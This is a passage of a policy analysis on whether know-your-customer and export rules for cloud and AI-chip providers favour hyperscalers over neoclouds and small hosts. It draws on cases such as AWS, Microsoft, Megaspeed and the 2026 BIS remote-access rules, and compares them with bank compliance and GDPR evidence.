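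The assumed fixed cost of $2 million a year would hardly matter to CoreWeave either. Its net interest expense in one quarter was $846 million, or more than $9 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). At that rate, $2 million equals about five hours of interest. But CoreWeave is much larger than most neoclouds, so this comparison doesn't show whether the cost would be a burden for a newcomer.

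A neocloud that earns most of its revenue from one customer may still have many others. CoreWeave got about 67 percent of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft. If the rest came from a few AI developers with contracts worth billions, checking them would cost almost nothing. If some of it came from people who rent a few chips by the hour, the cost would be higher. Suppose the neocloud in the example also opened 20,000 such accounts a year without earning any more revenue. Its verification costs would then be about 0.6 percent of revenue at $39 per account, and 2.4 percent at $500. That is noticeable in a business with heavy debts, but still far below the small host's share.

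A provider that depends on a few customers spends little on checks but loses a lot of revenue if one of those customers leaves. A customer that provided 30 percent of the hypothetical neocloud's revenue would be worth $150 million a year, or 75 times the fixed cost. If a check delayed that customer's contract by 31 days and the chips stood idle, the neocloud would lose nearly $13 million. But large customers usually commit well before they start using the chips, so a provider can check them in the meantime. While chips are scarce, it can also rent idle ones to someone else.

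Identity checks are more likely to favor hyperscalers over neoclouds when customers want chips the same day. A company that already has an Azure account may be able to rent them there without another check, whereas a neocloud would have to verify it as a new customer. An hour's delay might decide which provider the company chooses. Estimates of compliance costs would not include this possible advantage. But most of CoreWeave's customers sign contracts for several years, so the advantage would apply to only a small part of the business at a neocloud like CoreWeave.

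## Do large providers already verify customers better than small ones?

The existing-capacity explanation depends on how thoroughly large cloud providers already check their customers. The largest providers have tools that a small host would need to buy or build. But AWS, for example, appears to accept most customers after much lighter checks than a bank's, and a neocloud may know its few large customers better than AWS knows most of its own.

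### What hyperscalers check

To open an AWS account, applicants must add a valid payment method and then verify their phone number on a page called "Confirm your identity". AWS uses the number to verify identity and confirm who owns the account, according to its *Prerequisites for creating a new Amazon Web Services account*. In India, AWS also asks for the card's security code and charges two rupees, which it later refunds.

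These checks confirm that an applicant controls a card and a phone. AWS can't be sure who the applicant is, and it learns nothing about who owns the applicant's company, if there is one. The 2024 US proposal would have required much more verification of foreign customers.

AWS does ask some customers for further documents. In *Suspended AWS Account*, a post on AWS's support forum, a user describes sending a government identity document and proof of the payment method in May 2026, after AWS had suspended the account. In another post, *AWS account verification keeps getting rejected*, a user who lived outside the United States but owned an American company describes submitting the company's founding document, tax number and bank statement. The user complains that AWS kept rejecting them without saying what was wrong.

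Two complaints cannot show how often AWS makes such requests, but they suggest that AWS already has a system for receiving and reviewing the documents a know-your-customer rule would require. If the second user's company was legitimate, that complaint also shows that even a very rich provider can struggle to verify a customer whose papers come from two countries.

Google limits how many AI chips each customer can use. According to Google Cloud, a customer renting Nvidia H100 chips that Google may take back at short notice needs one quota for the region and another for all the AI chips it uses worldwide. Quotas differ between projects, and Google Cloud may raise them as a customer uses its services more. Quotas can be very strict for new customers. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a user wanted one chip for a speech project that would cost at most about $140 a month. The quota was zero,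 and Google's system automatically refused to raise it. Another user, in *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?*, quotes a refusal that cites the account's usage history and suggests contacting the sales team.

Google presumably uses quotas mainly to ration scarce chips and avoid unpaid bills. Quotas also make it harder for an anonymous newcomer to assemble a large cluster, and they send big buyers to a salesperson, who will want to know who the buyers are. But a usage history doesn't establish who a customer is, so a front company that paid its bills for several months might get a quota that Google had refused to an honest hobbyist.

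US sanctions and export laws forbid American providers of every size to serve certain parties, but largely leave it to the provider to work out how to identify them. OODA Loop reports that when Reuters asked about Chinese customers in 2024, AWS replied that it complied with all applicable US laws, including trade laws. That reply does not explain how AWS screens customers.

Microsoft also reviews national-security contracts before signing them. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes plans to make this review better at finding human rights risks. A small host with no military customers would hardly need such a process.

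### What neoclouds know about their customers

More than 100 neoclouds operate worldwide, and most depend on a few large customers, according to the market research report *Strategic Intelligence*. A neocloud gets to know such customers while negotiating their contracts, even if it has no compliance department, and the customers also investigate the neocloud. The security chiefs of AI laboratories now take part in the negotiations, according to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, a report by Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

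The neocloud may know much less about what such a customer does. Nanos and colleagues report that leading laboratories rent whole machines without the provider's software layer and generally give the neocloud's staff read-only access. The laboratories do this to protect their models, but it also limits how much the neocloud could monitor them under a know-your-customer rule.

Neoclouds that rent chips by the hour have the same difficulty with unfamiliar customers as AWS, and less usage history to draw on. It is unclear how carefully each provider screens such customers, so AWS's published sign-up steps do not prove that it checks customers better than CoreWeave or Lambda does.

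### Chinese customers on American clouds

Reuters reporters Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld used public tender documents, in which Chinese institutions describe what they are buying, to find that state-linked Chinese organizations in 2024 were using the clouds of Amazon and its rivals to access advanced chips they could not buy (*Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*). At least 11 organizations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services within a year, according to Verdict's *Chinese entities use cloud services to access restricted US AI chips* (2024). Some of them wanted Microsoft's services.

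Shenzhen University, for example, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to servers using Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. It went through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. AWS could have fully verified Yunda and still not known about the university, unless it also asked whom Yunda was buying for.

None of this broke US export rules, which at the time covered shipping the chips but not renting them out. AWS therefore had no legal duty to stop it, and the case is not evidence that its checks failed at what they were supposed to do. But the case does show that an intermediary can hide a customer's identity even at the largest cloud provider. AWS could have found the university, since reporters found it in public documents.

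The purchase was also far too small for Egan and Heim's scheme to cover. The broad US proposal would have addressed this kind of sale by requiring foreign resellers to identify their customers.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft faced a different problem in 2025, with a customer whose identity it knew. Israel's Ministry of Defense bought software, cloud services and AI services from Microsoft under what the company called a standard commercial relationship. Employees and members of the public had raised concerns that the Israeli military was using these services to harm civilians in Gaza.

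In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence of this, and no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service. Its staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

On August 6, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft's terms prohibit such use, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account and had therefore disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft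 review*).

The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and employees' messages. The evidence included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not access their content in this kind of investigation. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

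Verifying who a customer is therefore doesn't reveal what the customer does. Checking a passport, a company registry or beneficial owners would have added nothing here. Microsoft had the money and staff to look at content but had chosen not to, for reasons that many customers would approve of. A small provider that promised not to look at content either would be just as unable to see what its customers were doing.

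Microsoft could still learn something from billing and storage records once the Guardian told it what to look for. A provider that regularly compared such records with the purpose of a contract might notice a problem earlier. Microsoft now plans periodic reviews when the scope or circumstances of a customer's work change, and employees can report concerns through a new internal channel. These measures may help, but they require people who understand the customer's work, and no provider could afford such people for every account.

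The episode also partly supports the public-spirit explanation. Microsoft gave up business that no know-your-customer law required it to refuse, although it acted under pressure from the press and its own employees. Its later summary refers to reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. The digital rights group EFF had asked Google and Amazon how they applied their own human rights promises, and neither gave a substantive reply. One provider's refusal may therefore only move a harmful use elsewhere, but identity checks like those the US government proposed would not have prevented that.

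### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company with subsidiaries in several countries, including three in Malaysia. US authorities suspect it of helping Chinese customers obtain Nvidia chips in breach of export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) notes that no authority has found that it broke the rules.

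Megaspeed took its present name in March 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November. According to the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The departments say that in June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company in Singapore together with local police. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

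On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. American firms now need a license to deal with them, and Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that the government will probably refuse most applications. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that Commerce based its decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any had happened. Bot Mutiny knew of no criminal charges. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases.

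One of the newly listed companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia. Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

Megaspeed must have known who Apex was, since a company does not accept a prepayment of that size from a stranger. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of helping its customers evade the rules. If they are right, better identity software would not have prevented the evasion. Know-your-customer rules rely on the provider to check its customers and report what it finds, so they are weak against a provider that prefers not to report.

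In such a case, the chip supplier's check on the cloud company may be more useful. Thairath Online reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported Nvidia equipment worth thousands of times the cash it held and did not explain where the money came from. This is an ambiguous warning sign, though, because a cloud company with little cash can buy many chips using customers' prepayments, which CoreWeave also relies on.

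Nvidia, one of the world's richest companies, accepted Megaspeed as a partner and stopped selling to it only after investigators had asked for records. The dates suggest the government's inquiry prompted the decision, although Nvidia may have had its own doubts. Megaspeed was also large. Its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix alone had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit (roughly US$2.2 billion) at the end of 2024.

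In a separate case, Singapore prosecutors brought fraud-related charges against three men in 2025 over statements about who would receive Nvidia hardware. One of the men and his companies are contesting all the charges, Singapore Law Watch reports. Chip sellers, like cloud providers, may have to rely on what an intermediary tells them.

### Security tests of 25 AI clouds

The best comparison of technical competence across AI clouds comes from SemiAnalysis. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, mostly neoclouds but also Microsoft Azure. The providers supplied the clusters, and the testers worked as ordinary customers would. They checked whether the installed software was at least as recent as the oldest version without known flaws, and looked for mistakes in how the provider had set up its networks, storage and monitoring. They also interviewed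 providers and their customers. They used only weaknesses that were already public, some of them for more than three years.

Many of the failures were in isolation, which keeps customers who share equipment from seeing or interfering with one another. On one provider's network, the testers could list 532 machines and connection points, including some that belonged to other customers. Another provider had given its monitoring page a key that could read the activity records of every customer, including banks, telecommunications companies and a national intelligence agency. At a third, the testers used two of their own accounts to show that one customer could run programs on another's machines. The provider eventually fixed the problem.

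Most neoclouds had no automated system for following security warnings and installed updates monthly or less often. The testers knew of only one neocloud, Together, that paid outsiders for finding flaws, whereas Microsoft and Google offer six-figure rewards. However, Azure's Nvidia driver was older than the recommended minimum in both environments tested. In another comparison, Azure passed four version checks, all of which an unnamed, lower-rated provider failed.

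The examples describe individual providers, so they show how serious the failures were more reliably than how common they are. SemiAnalysis also sells research on this industry, but its testers reproduced the problems and reported them to the providers, which makes the findings much stronger than a survey of opinions.

The isolation results don't show which providers verify customers well. A provider could keep its customers perfectly separate without knowing their names, or check every customer's passport and still leave its monitoring system open. The results are more relevant to Microsoft's proposed data center license, which would have included cybersecurity standards. Some neoclouds would probably have failed to meet those standards if they were rigorous, and customers would have had good reason to welcome that.

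Data security is indirectly relevant to know-your-customer rules, which would make providers collect passports and ownership records. A provider that cannot protect its customers' data might lose those records too. On one platform, the testers could see the customers of resellers, which means the provider's monitoring data contained traces of people with whom it had no contract. Such data might help trace users behind an intermediary, but it also gives an intruder more to steal.

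### Where the gap lies

Size probably matters most for accounts that customers open themselves. AWS can spread the cost of fraud detection and document review over far more accounts than a small host can. Still, AWS's sign-up steps are consistent with BSA's warning that the 2024 proposal went far beyond existing processes. Hyperscalers could expand their checks sooner than small hosts could, but they would still have to add a great deal to comply. The amount of work left helps explain why they supported customer checks but not the broad proposal.

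How well a provider knows its large customers depends more on how many customers it has than on its own size. A neocloud with five clients can know all of them, while a hyperscaler deals with large clients through its sales staff and with everyone else through a web page. Under a narrow rule on large-scale AI computing, both kinds of provider would therefore need information that they mostly have already. Microsoft's existing ability to verify large customers is a plausible reason for it to support such a rule, but the rule would give it little advantage over an established neocloud.

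A provider's age seems to matter for its security and its usage records. One neocloud that had left out a network protection blamed the rush to get machines ready for the testers. Older providers have had more time to correct such mistakes. They also have years of records of payments and past behavior to judge customers by, which newcomers lack however much money they raise.

A provider's country matters mainly because it determines which laws the provider must obey and who can inspect it. The 2024 proposal would have placed its main duties on American providers and reached a company like Megaspeed only if it resold an American provider's capacity. The US government instead used export controls, and in November 2026 it tightened them to restrict Chinese firms' remote access to chips in Singapore and some neighboring countries. A small American host and a large Singapore cloud company may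 both have weak customer checks, but the American host needs cheaper tools, while the Singapore company needs a regulator that can examine its records.

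## Did rules in other industries push out small firms?

The United States has never put a know-your-customer rule for ordinary cloud accounts into force, so nobody can measure how many small providers such a rule would put out of business. Economists have studied small firms under two comparable sets of rules: the duty of American banks to check their customers, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In both cases some business moved toward the largest firms, but the shift among banks was modest and much of the shift among web companies soon reversed.

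### What compliance costs small banks

The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* compares banks' compliance costs in 2014 with their noninterest expenses, roughly their running costs. Compliance made up 8.7 percent of those expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets and 2.9 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. St. Louis Fed researchers later found a narrower gap in three years of data from more than 1,000 banks. The smallest banks spent nearly 10 percent and the largest just over 5 percent, according to *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*, a summary by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which runs the survey behind the figures.

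*Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems 2025) used the same survey for 2015 to 2024. Between 370 and 606 banks a year estimated how much of five kinds of expense went to compliance. Siems compared the smallest quarter of these banks, which in 2024 had less than $188 million in assets, with the largest quarter, which had more than $922 million. Even the banks in the largest quarter were much smaller than a national bank. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly averages.

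| Expense | Share spent on compliance, smallest quarter | Share spent on compliance, largest quarter | Years with a significant gap (5% level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% | 10 of 10 |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% | 10 of 10 |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% | 1 of 10 |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% | 9 of 10 |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% | 10 of 10 |

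Bankers made these estimates themselves, and those who want lighter rules have a reason to estimate high. About nine in ten banks did not take part. Still, the gap appears every year and in almost every kind of expense. Exaggeration alone would not easily explain that unless small banks exaggerated more than larger ones.

CSBS (2025) reports that community bankers in its 2025 survey attributed more than a third of their accounting and auditing costs, and just over a quarter of their consulting costs, to compliance. But regulation fell to sixth among their external concerns, according to CSBS's *Net Interest Margins Bump Reg Burden as Top Community Bank Concern* (2025). In CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), their top two external concerns were again the margin they earn on lending and the growth of their deposits.

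These figures cover every kind of banking regulation, including capital and lending rules that have no equivalent in the cloud. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, measured the cost of the Bank Secrecy Act alone in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). It studied 11 banks and credit unions, too few to represent the industry. In 2018, complying with the Act cost the three smallest about 2 percent of their operating expenses on average, and the three largest about 0.6 percent.

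The cost of checking each new customer did not follow the same pattern. It ranged from $5 to $44 and averaged $15. The largest bank paid the most, while the two smallest credit unions paid $7 and $8. Staff needed about 30 minutes to check a personal account and more than an hour for a business account, where they often had to identify the beneficial owners. These figures exclude software and later monitoring.

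GAO's results suggest that the Commerce Department's figure of $39 per check is more reasonable than the $500 to $4,500 that the i2Coalition cited, at least for ordinary customers. They also show that a very small firm can run a customer identification program cheaply. The two smallest credit unions spent about $14,000 and $16,000 a year complying with the whole Act, whereas one of the i2Coalition's members expected to spend more than $1 million setting up a program.

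But each of those credit unions opened fewer than 200 accounts in 2018, so its staff could do most of the work by hand. A small host that signs up 50,000 customers a year through a web page would have to automate the checks or hire many people. At GAO's average of $15 each, the checks would cost $750,000, or 3.75 percent of revenue for a host earning $20 million, excluding software.

### Did small banks close, merge or retreat?

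The number of American banks fell from 5,338 in 2015 to 3,914 in 2024, by Siems's count. Customer checks may have contributed, but so could technology, interest rates and many other things. Siems found that the smallest banks in the survey usually earned lower returns on assets than the largest, but warned that compliance costs may not be the reason.

Siems also describes Cyree's 2016 study of bank holding companies with less than $5 billion in assets. Cyree found modest cost increases after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which introduced customer identification programs, and much larger ones after the Dodd–Frank Act, the broad financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis. So identity checks seem to have been a fairly small part of what small banks complain about.

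The best evidence on anti-money-laundering rules comes from *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026), which studies what happened after US authorities began enforcing these rules much more strictly in late 2012. That November, regulators took away First Bank of Delaware's charter. In December, the global bank HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion to settle money laundering charges.

The rules were the same across the country, but complying with them took more work in places with more drug money. Ağca and colleagues therefore compared counties that the White House had designated as drug trafficking areas with other counties from 2010 to 2016. They classed a bank as large if it was in the top 1 percent by deposits and had at least 100 branches, and small otherwise. Their strictest test controlled for anything that affected all banks in a county, or all of one bank's branches, in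 a given year.

After 2012, the number of small-bank branches in the trafficking counties fell by roughly 3 percent relative to other counties. The number of large-bank branches there rose by roughly 3 to 6 percent relative to small-bank branches, and deposits also shifted toward large banks. The total number of branches hardly changed. Total lending to small businesses didn't fall, because large banks made up for the drop in small banks' lending.

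When Ağca and colleagues matched the trafficking counties with similar counties in the same state, the shift in branches was smaller and no longer statistically significant, but the shift in deposits was significant. They could not rule out that large banks expanded because they feared prosecution less. Bank failures and acquisitions followed similar patterns in both groups of counties. The study is fairly good evidence that small banks retreated from places where compliance was expensive, but it does not show that compliance made them merge or fail.

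Large banks are unlikely to have asked for this crackdown. HSBC was its best-known target, and JPMorgan had added 4,000 compliance employees by 2013. Large banks still gained ground on small banks in the affected counties. Likewise, if stricter customer checks moved business from small hosts to hyperscalers, that would not by itself show that the hyperscalers supported the checks for that reason.

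A firm may also need less scale to comply efficiently than the gap between the smallest and largest banks suggests. The FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits, found in an older study of community banks' overall costs that most types of lender gained no significant savings from growing beyond $500 million in assets. In many cases, banks had most of the savings by $100 million. If cloud compliance works similarly, it would handicap very small hosts but matter little to an established neocloud.

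### Dropping risky customers

Banks can also save money by refusing the customers who take the most work to check. A GAO survey published in February 2018 estimated that 80 percent of banks near the border with Mexico, give or take 11 percentage points, limited or refused accounts for customers who posed a high risk of money laundering. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) examined banks that served money transmitters, the companies people use to send money abroad. Of the 86 banks that responded, 40 had closed at least one money transmitter's account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering.

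Banks told GAO that the cost of anti-money-laundering compliance was a major barrier to serving cannabis businesses, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *Compliance burden key barrier to cannabis banking, GAO finds*. Some refusals may keep out money launderers, as the rules intend, but a bank that refuses a whole category of customers also turns away honest ones.

Cloud providers would have the same temptation. Under the 2024 US proposal, a small host could have avoided much of the verification by accepting only American customers, though it would still have had to establish who was American. A hyperscaler earns too much abroad to do that. The rule might therefore have pushed small hosts out of foreign business without closing any of them, much as small banks withdrew from the trafficking counties.

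### How far the comparison with banks goes

Like banks, small hosts have many customers who each bring in little money. The comparison with banks is much weaker for neoclouds, which depend on a few large customers.

Banks also differ from cloud providers in having deposit insurance. Insured depositors have little reason to worry that a small bank will fail, so small banks can compete with large ones on service and price. Cloud customers have no such protection for their data, so a small host may already be at a disadvantage with cautious customers. A government-approved identification program might reassure some of them, though it would be little evidence of data security.

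Banks must also monitor payments and report suspicious ones. In GAO's sample, reporting accounted for about 28 percent of compliance costs on average, almost as much as customer checks. The 2024 cloud proposal had no equivalent requirement for ordinary accounts, so bank percentages may overstate what the proposal would have cost a provider with a similar number of customers.

### Europe's privacy law and web technology companies

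A commercial website often runs code from many outside companies, for instance to show advertisements or count visitors. Under the GDPR, website owners could be liable if one of these vendors mishandled visitors' personal data. Owners did not know how strictly regulators would enforce the law, so they had a reason to drop vendors they did not need or trust.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. Within a week, the sites' use of vendors fell by 15 percent for visitors in the EU. Website owners were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained share, as the trade publication AdExchanger reported in *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds*.

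The effect did not last in most of the market. Johnson and colleagues found that by the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels. The change persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. A study that ended in the summer of 2018 would have made the law look much worse for small vendors than one that ended that December.

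In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law to six months after it. Websites cut back their use of outside vendors, and less popular sites cut back the most. Concentration increased here too. Google lost business, but relatively less than other vendors did, so its share of important markets such as advertising and analytics grew. The data stop too early to show whether Google kept this advantage.

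Peukert and colleagues also found that websites outside the law's reach reduced their use of vendors. Some may have wanted one policy for all their visitors, or expected similar laws elsewhere. A cloud provider might likewise run full checks on American customers, even if the law required them only for foreign ones. The rule would then cost more than an estimate based on its wording.

In March 2019, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for new internet rules and urged more countries to adopt privacy laws like the GDPR. Facebook had gained market share when the GDPR took effect, so self-interest could explain the call. But Facebook had already paid to comply in Europe, so it could equally have wanted one set of rules everywhere, or it could have wanted to repair its reputation after a series of privacy scandals. The market data don't show which of these was the motive.

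### Would cloud customers also drop small providers?

Under the GDPR, small vendors lost business mainly because the website owners who used them feared liability. Most know-your-customer proposals would put the duty on the cloud provider. A company renting a server would not break the law if its host failed to check other customers properly, so it would have much less reason to leave a small host than those website owners had to leave a small vendor.

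Microsoft's 2023 plan was an exception because it would have required developers to use a licensed data center. A developer unsure whether a neocloud would get or keep its license might have chosen Azure to be safe. The European evidence is therefore more relevant to Microsoft's licensing proposal than to customer checks.

Even then, the effect would probably develop more slowly. A website owner can remove a vendor by deleting a few lines of code, but an AI developer may have a multi-year contract and would have to find thousands of scarce chips elsewhere. But if developers did leave, they might not come back as quickly as websites did.

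### Chips, power and capital

Opening a small bank branch or writing a web analytics tool takes little scarce equipment, but a company renting out AI computing needs chips, electricity and a lot of money before it has anything to sell. Compliance could still stop a newcomer that would otherwise succeed, but only if it adds noticeably to those costs.

The table compares them for four hypothetical newcomers. The assumptions are that each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, that the newcomer borrows the whole amount at 12 percent, and that each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. Compliance costs $2 million a year, the same fixed cost assumed earlier for three hypothetical cloud firms.

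| Chips | Equipment cost | Power needed | Interest per year | Compliance as a share of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4 million | 0.15 megawatts | $480,000 | 417% |
| 1,000 | $40 million | 1.5 megawatts | $4.8 million | 42% |
| 10,000 | $400 million | 15 megawatts | $48 million | 4% |
| 100,000 | $4 billion | 150 megawatts | $480 million | 0.4% |

For a firm with 10,000 chips or more, compliance costs very little compared with borrowing, and the firm must also cover electricity, staff and the chips' loss of value. Delays may be a bigger obstacle than money. A newcomer may wait a long time for chips and a connection to the power grid, but it can buy identity checks straight away.

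For a newcomer with 100 chips, however, $2 million a year would be a serious obstacle. This result depends on the assumed $2 million cost. The Commerce Department's highest estimate for a firm with no foreign resellers or AI training to report is about $82,000 a year, only about a sixth of what the newcomer would pay in interest.

A narrow rule on large-scale AI work would not affect the newcomer. If its 100 chips were H100s, a customer using all of them at full theoretical speed would need about 32 years to perform 10^26 calculations, the threshold in California's SB 1047.

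Unlike AI chips, ordinary servers are cheap and easy to get, and a small host can start with a few of them in someone else's data center. Because little else keeps newcomers out, an expensive identity check could become the largest barrier to entering the hosting business.

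## Who gains from the export rules on remote access to AI chips?

The United States never finished its 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers, but in 2026 it began to require customer checks through export controls. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made such checks a condition of selling certain AI chips to China. Since November 19, it has also required licenses to supply chips to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Neither rule distinguishes between large and small cloud providers, but the November rule treats American providers differently from foreign ones and gives every American provider an advantage in five countries.

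### Customer checks as a condition of selling to China

Before January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse any license to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

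To qualify, the seller must certify that the Chinese buyer will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The seller must also give BIS the buyer's description of those procedures, and list any intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the seller must also verify that military users and parties on the Entity List will not get access to the chips or to any algorithm trained on them. The seller must also verify that the buyer and its customers will not pass on a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. The requirement on weights goes further than a bank's identity check because it covers what customers do with a model after they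 have trained it.

BIS used the word "rigorous" only in its explanation of the rule. The regulation requires a description of the procedures but does not list the documents a buyer must collect, so BIS can decide case by case whether the checks are good enough. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes per application, which can only cover filling out the form. BIS did not estimate what the checks would cost the buyer, and it did no analysis of small firms because the law did not require one.

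Small American cloud providers have little reason to object to the rules, because the compliance work falls on the chip seller and the Chinese buyer. A neocloud that serves its customers from Virginia, for example, does not have to do anything to comply.

American providers may even gain from another condition. The seller has to show that its exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, and that China and Macau will receive no more than half as much computing power from a given chip model as American customers have received. When chips are scarce, this helps anyone who buys them for use in the United States, including both neoclouds and Microsoft, although Microsoft buys many more.

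### A limit on what Chinese companies can rent

The January rule did not cover chips in other countries. BIS had concluded in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through a cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully rent one abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026).

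Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know that it will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will review applications case by case, so an operator may still get permission to serve a Chinese customer.

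A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the calculation is:

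1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

An operator would cross the limit with 758 Nvidia H100s, or with 334 of the later B200s, which each have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000.

This threshold is low compared with earlier proposals for large-scale AI computing, such as California's SB 1047, which would have applied to clusters of roughly 100,000 H100s. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, 758 H100s cost about $30 million, which a fairly small neocloud can afford. A small host with ordinary servers has no chips that count toward the threshold.

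The limit is also set in TPP, which measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme and SB 1047 both counted the calculations a customer performed. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s for a year without crossing the limit. At full theoretical speed, they would perform about 4.7 × 10^25 calculations on 8-bit numbers, or half as many on the 16-bit numbers that developers more commonly use for training. Both figures are below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26, but even the lower one is close to common estimates of the number of calculations used to train GPT-4. Real training runs reach only part of the theoretical speed, so the company would perform fewer calculations in practice.

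### What an operator has to find out

An operator needs more than a customer's name and billing address to apply this limit. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries. Suppose a start-up in Singapore asks for 1,000 H100s. Its registration papers show that it is owned by a Cayman Islands company, which belongs to a group based in Hangzhou. The start-up's ultimate parent is Chinese, so the chips need a license.

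The license depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the operator has to look beyond the parent. A Chinese fund with a 15 percent stake would fall below the usual 25 percent threshold for a beneficial owner. The operator would still have to find the fund and judge whether it controls the company in some other way, and software that compares a passport with a photograph is little help with this.

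Even a bank-style review of a single large customer would cost very little compared with the customer's rent. Renting 758 H100s would cost about $13.3 million a year at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

Compliance is harder with many small customers. BIS describes the limit as an aggregate, so a cautious operator would add together everything it rents to Chinese companies at a site. Ten customers with 80 H100s each would then exceed the limit, although none comes close alone. An operator that rents chips by the hour would have to find out who owns customers that may have given it only a card and a phone number. This would probably be more work for AWS, which lets people open accounts that way, than for a neocloud with five tenants.

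According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", meaning facilities with a network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that provides a Chinese company with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites needs a license, because the total is about 12.7 million TPP. It would not need one if the sites were separate, since each provides only about 6.3 million. Hyperscalers sell the ability to move work among their data centers, so they are more likely than a neocloud with a single building to have linked sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

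A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated providers stays under the limit at all of them, and no provider can see the total. The company would find it difficult to train one model across the four providers' data centers, but it could easily run finished models across them.

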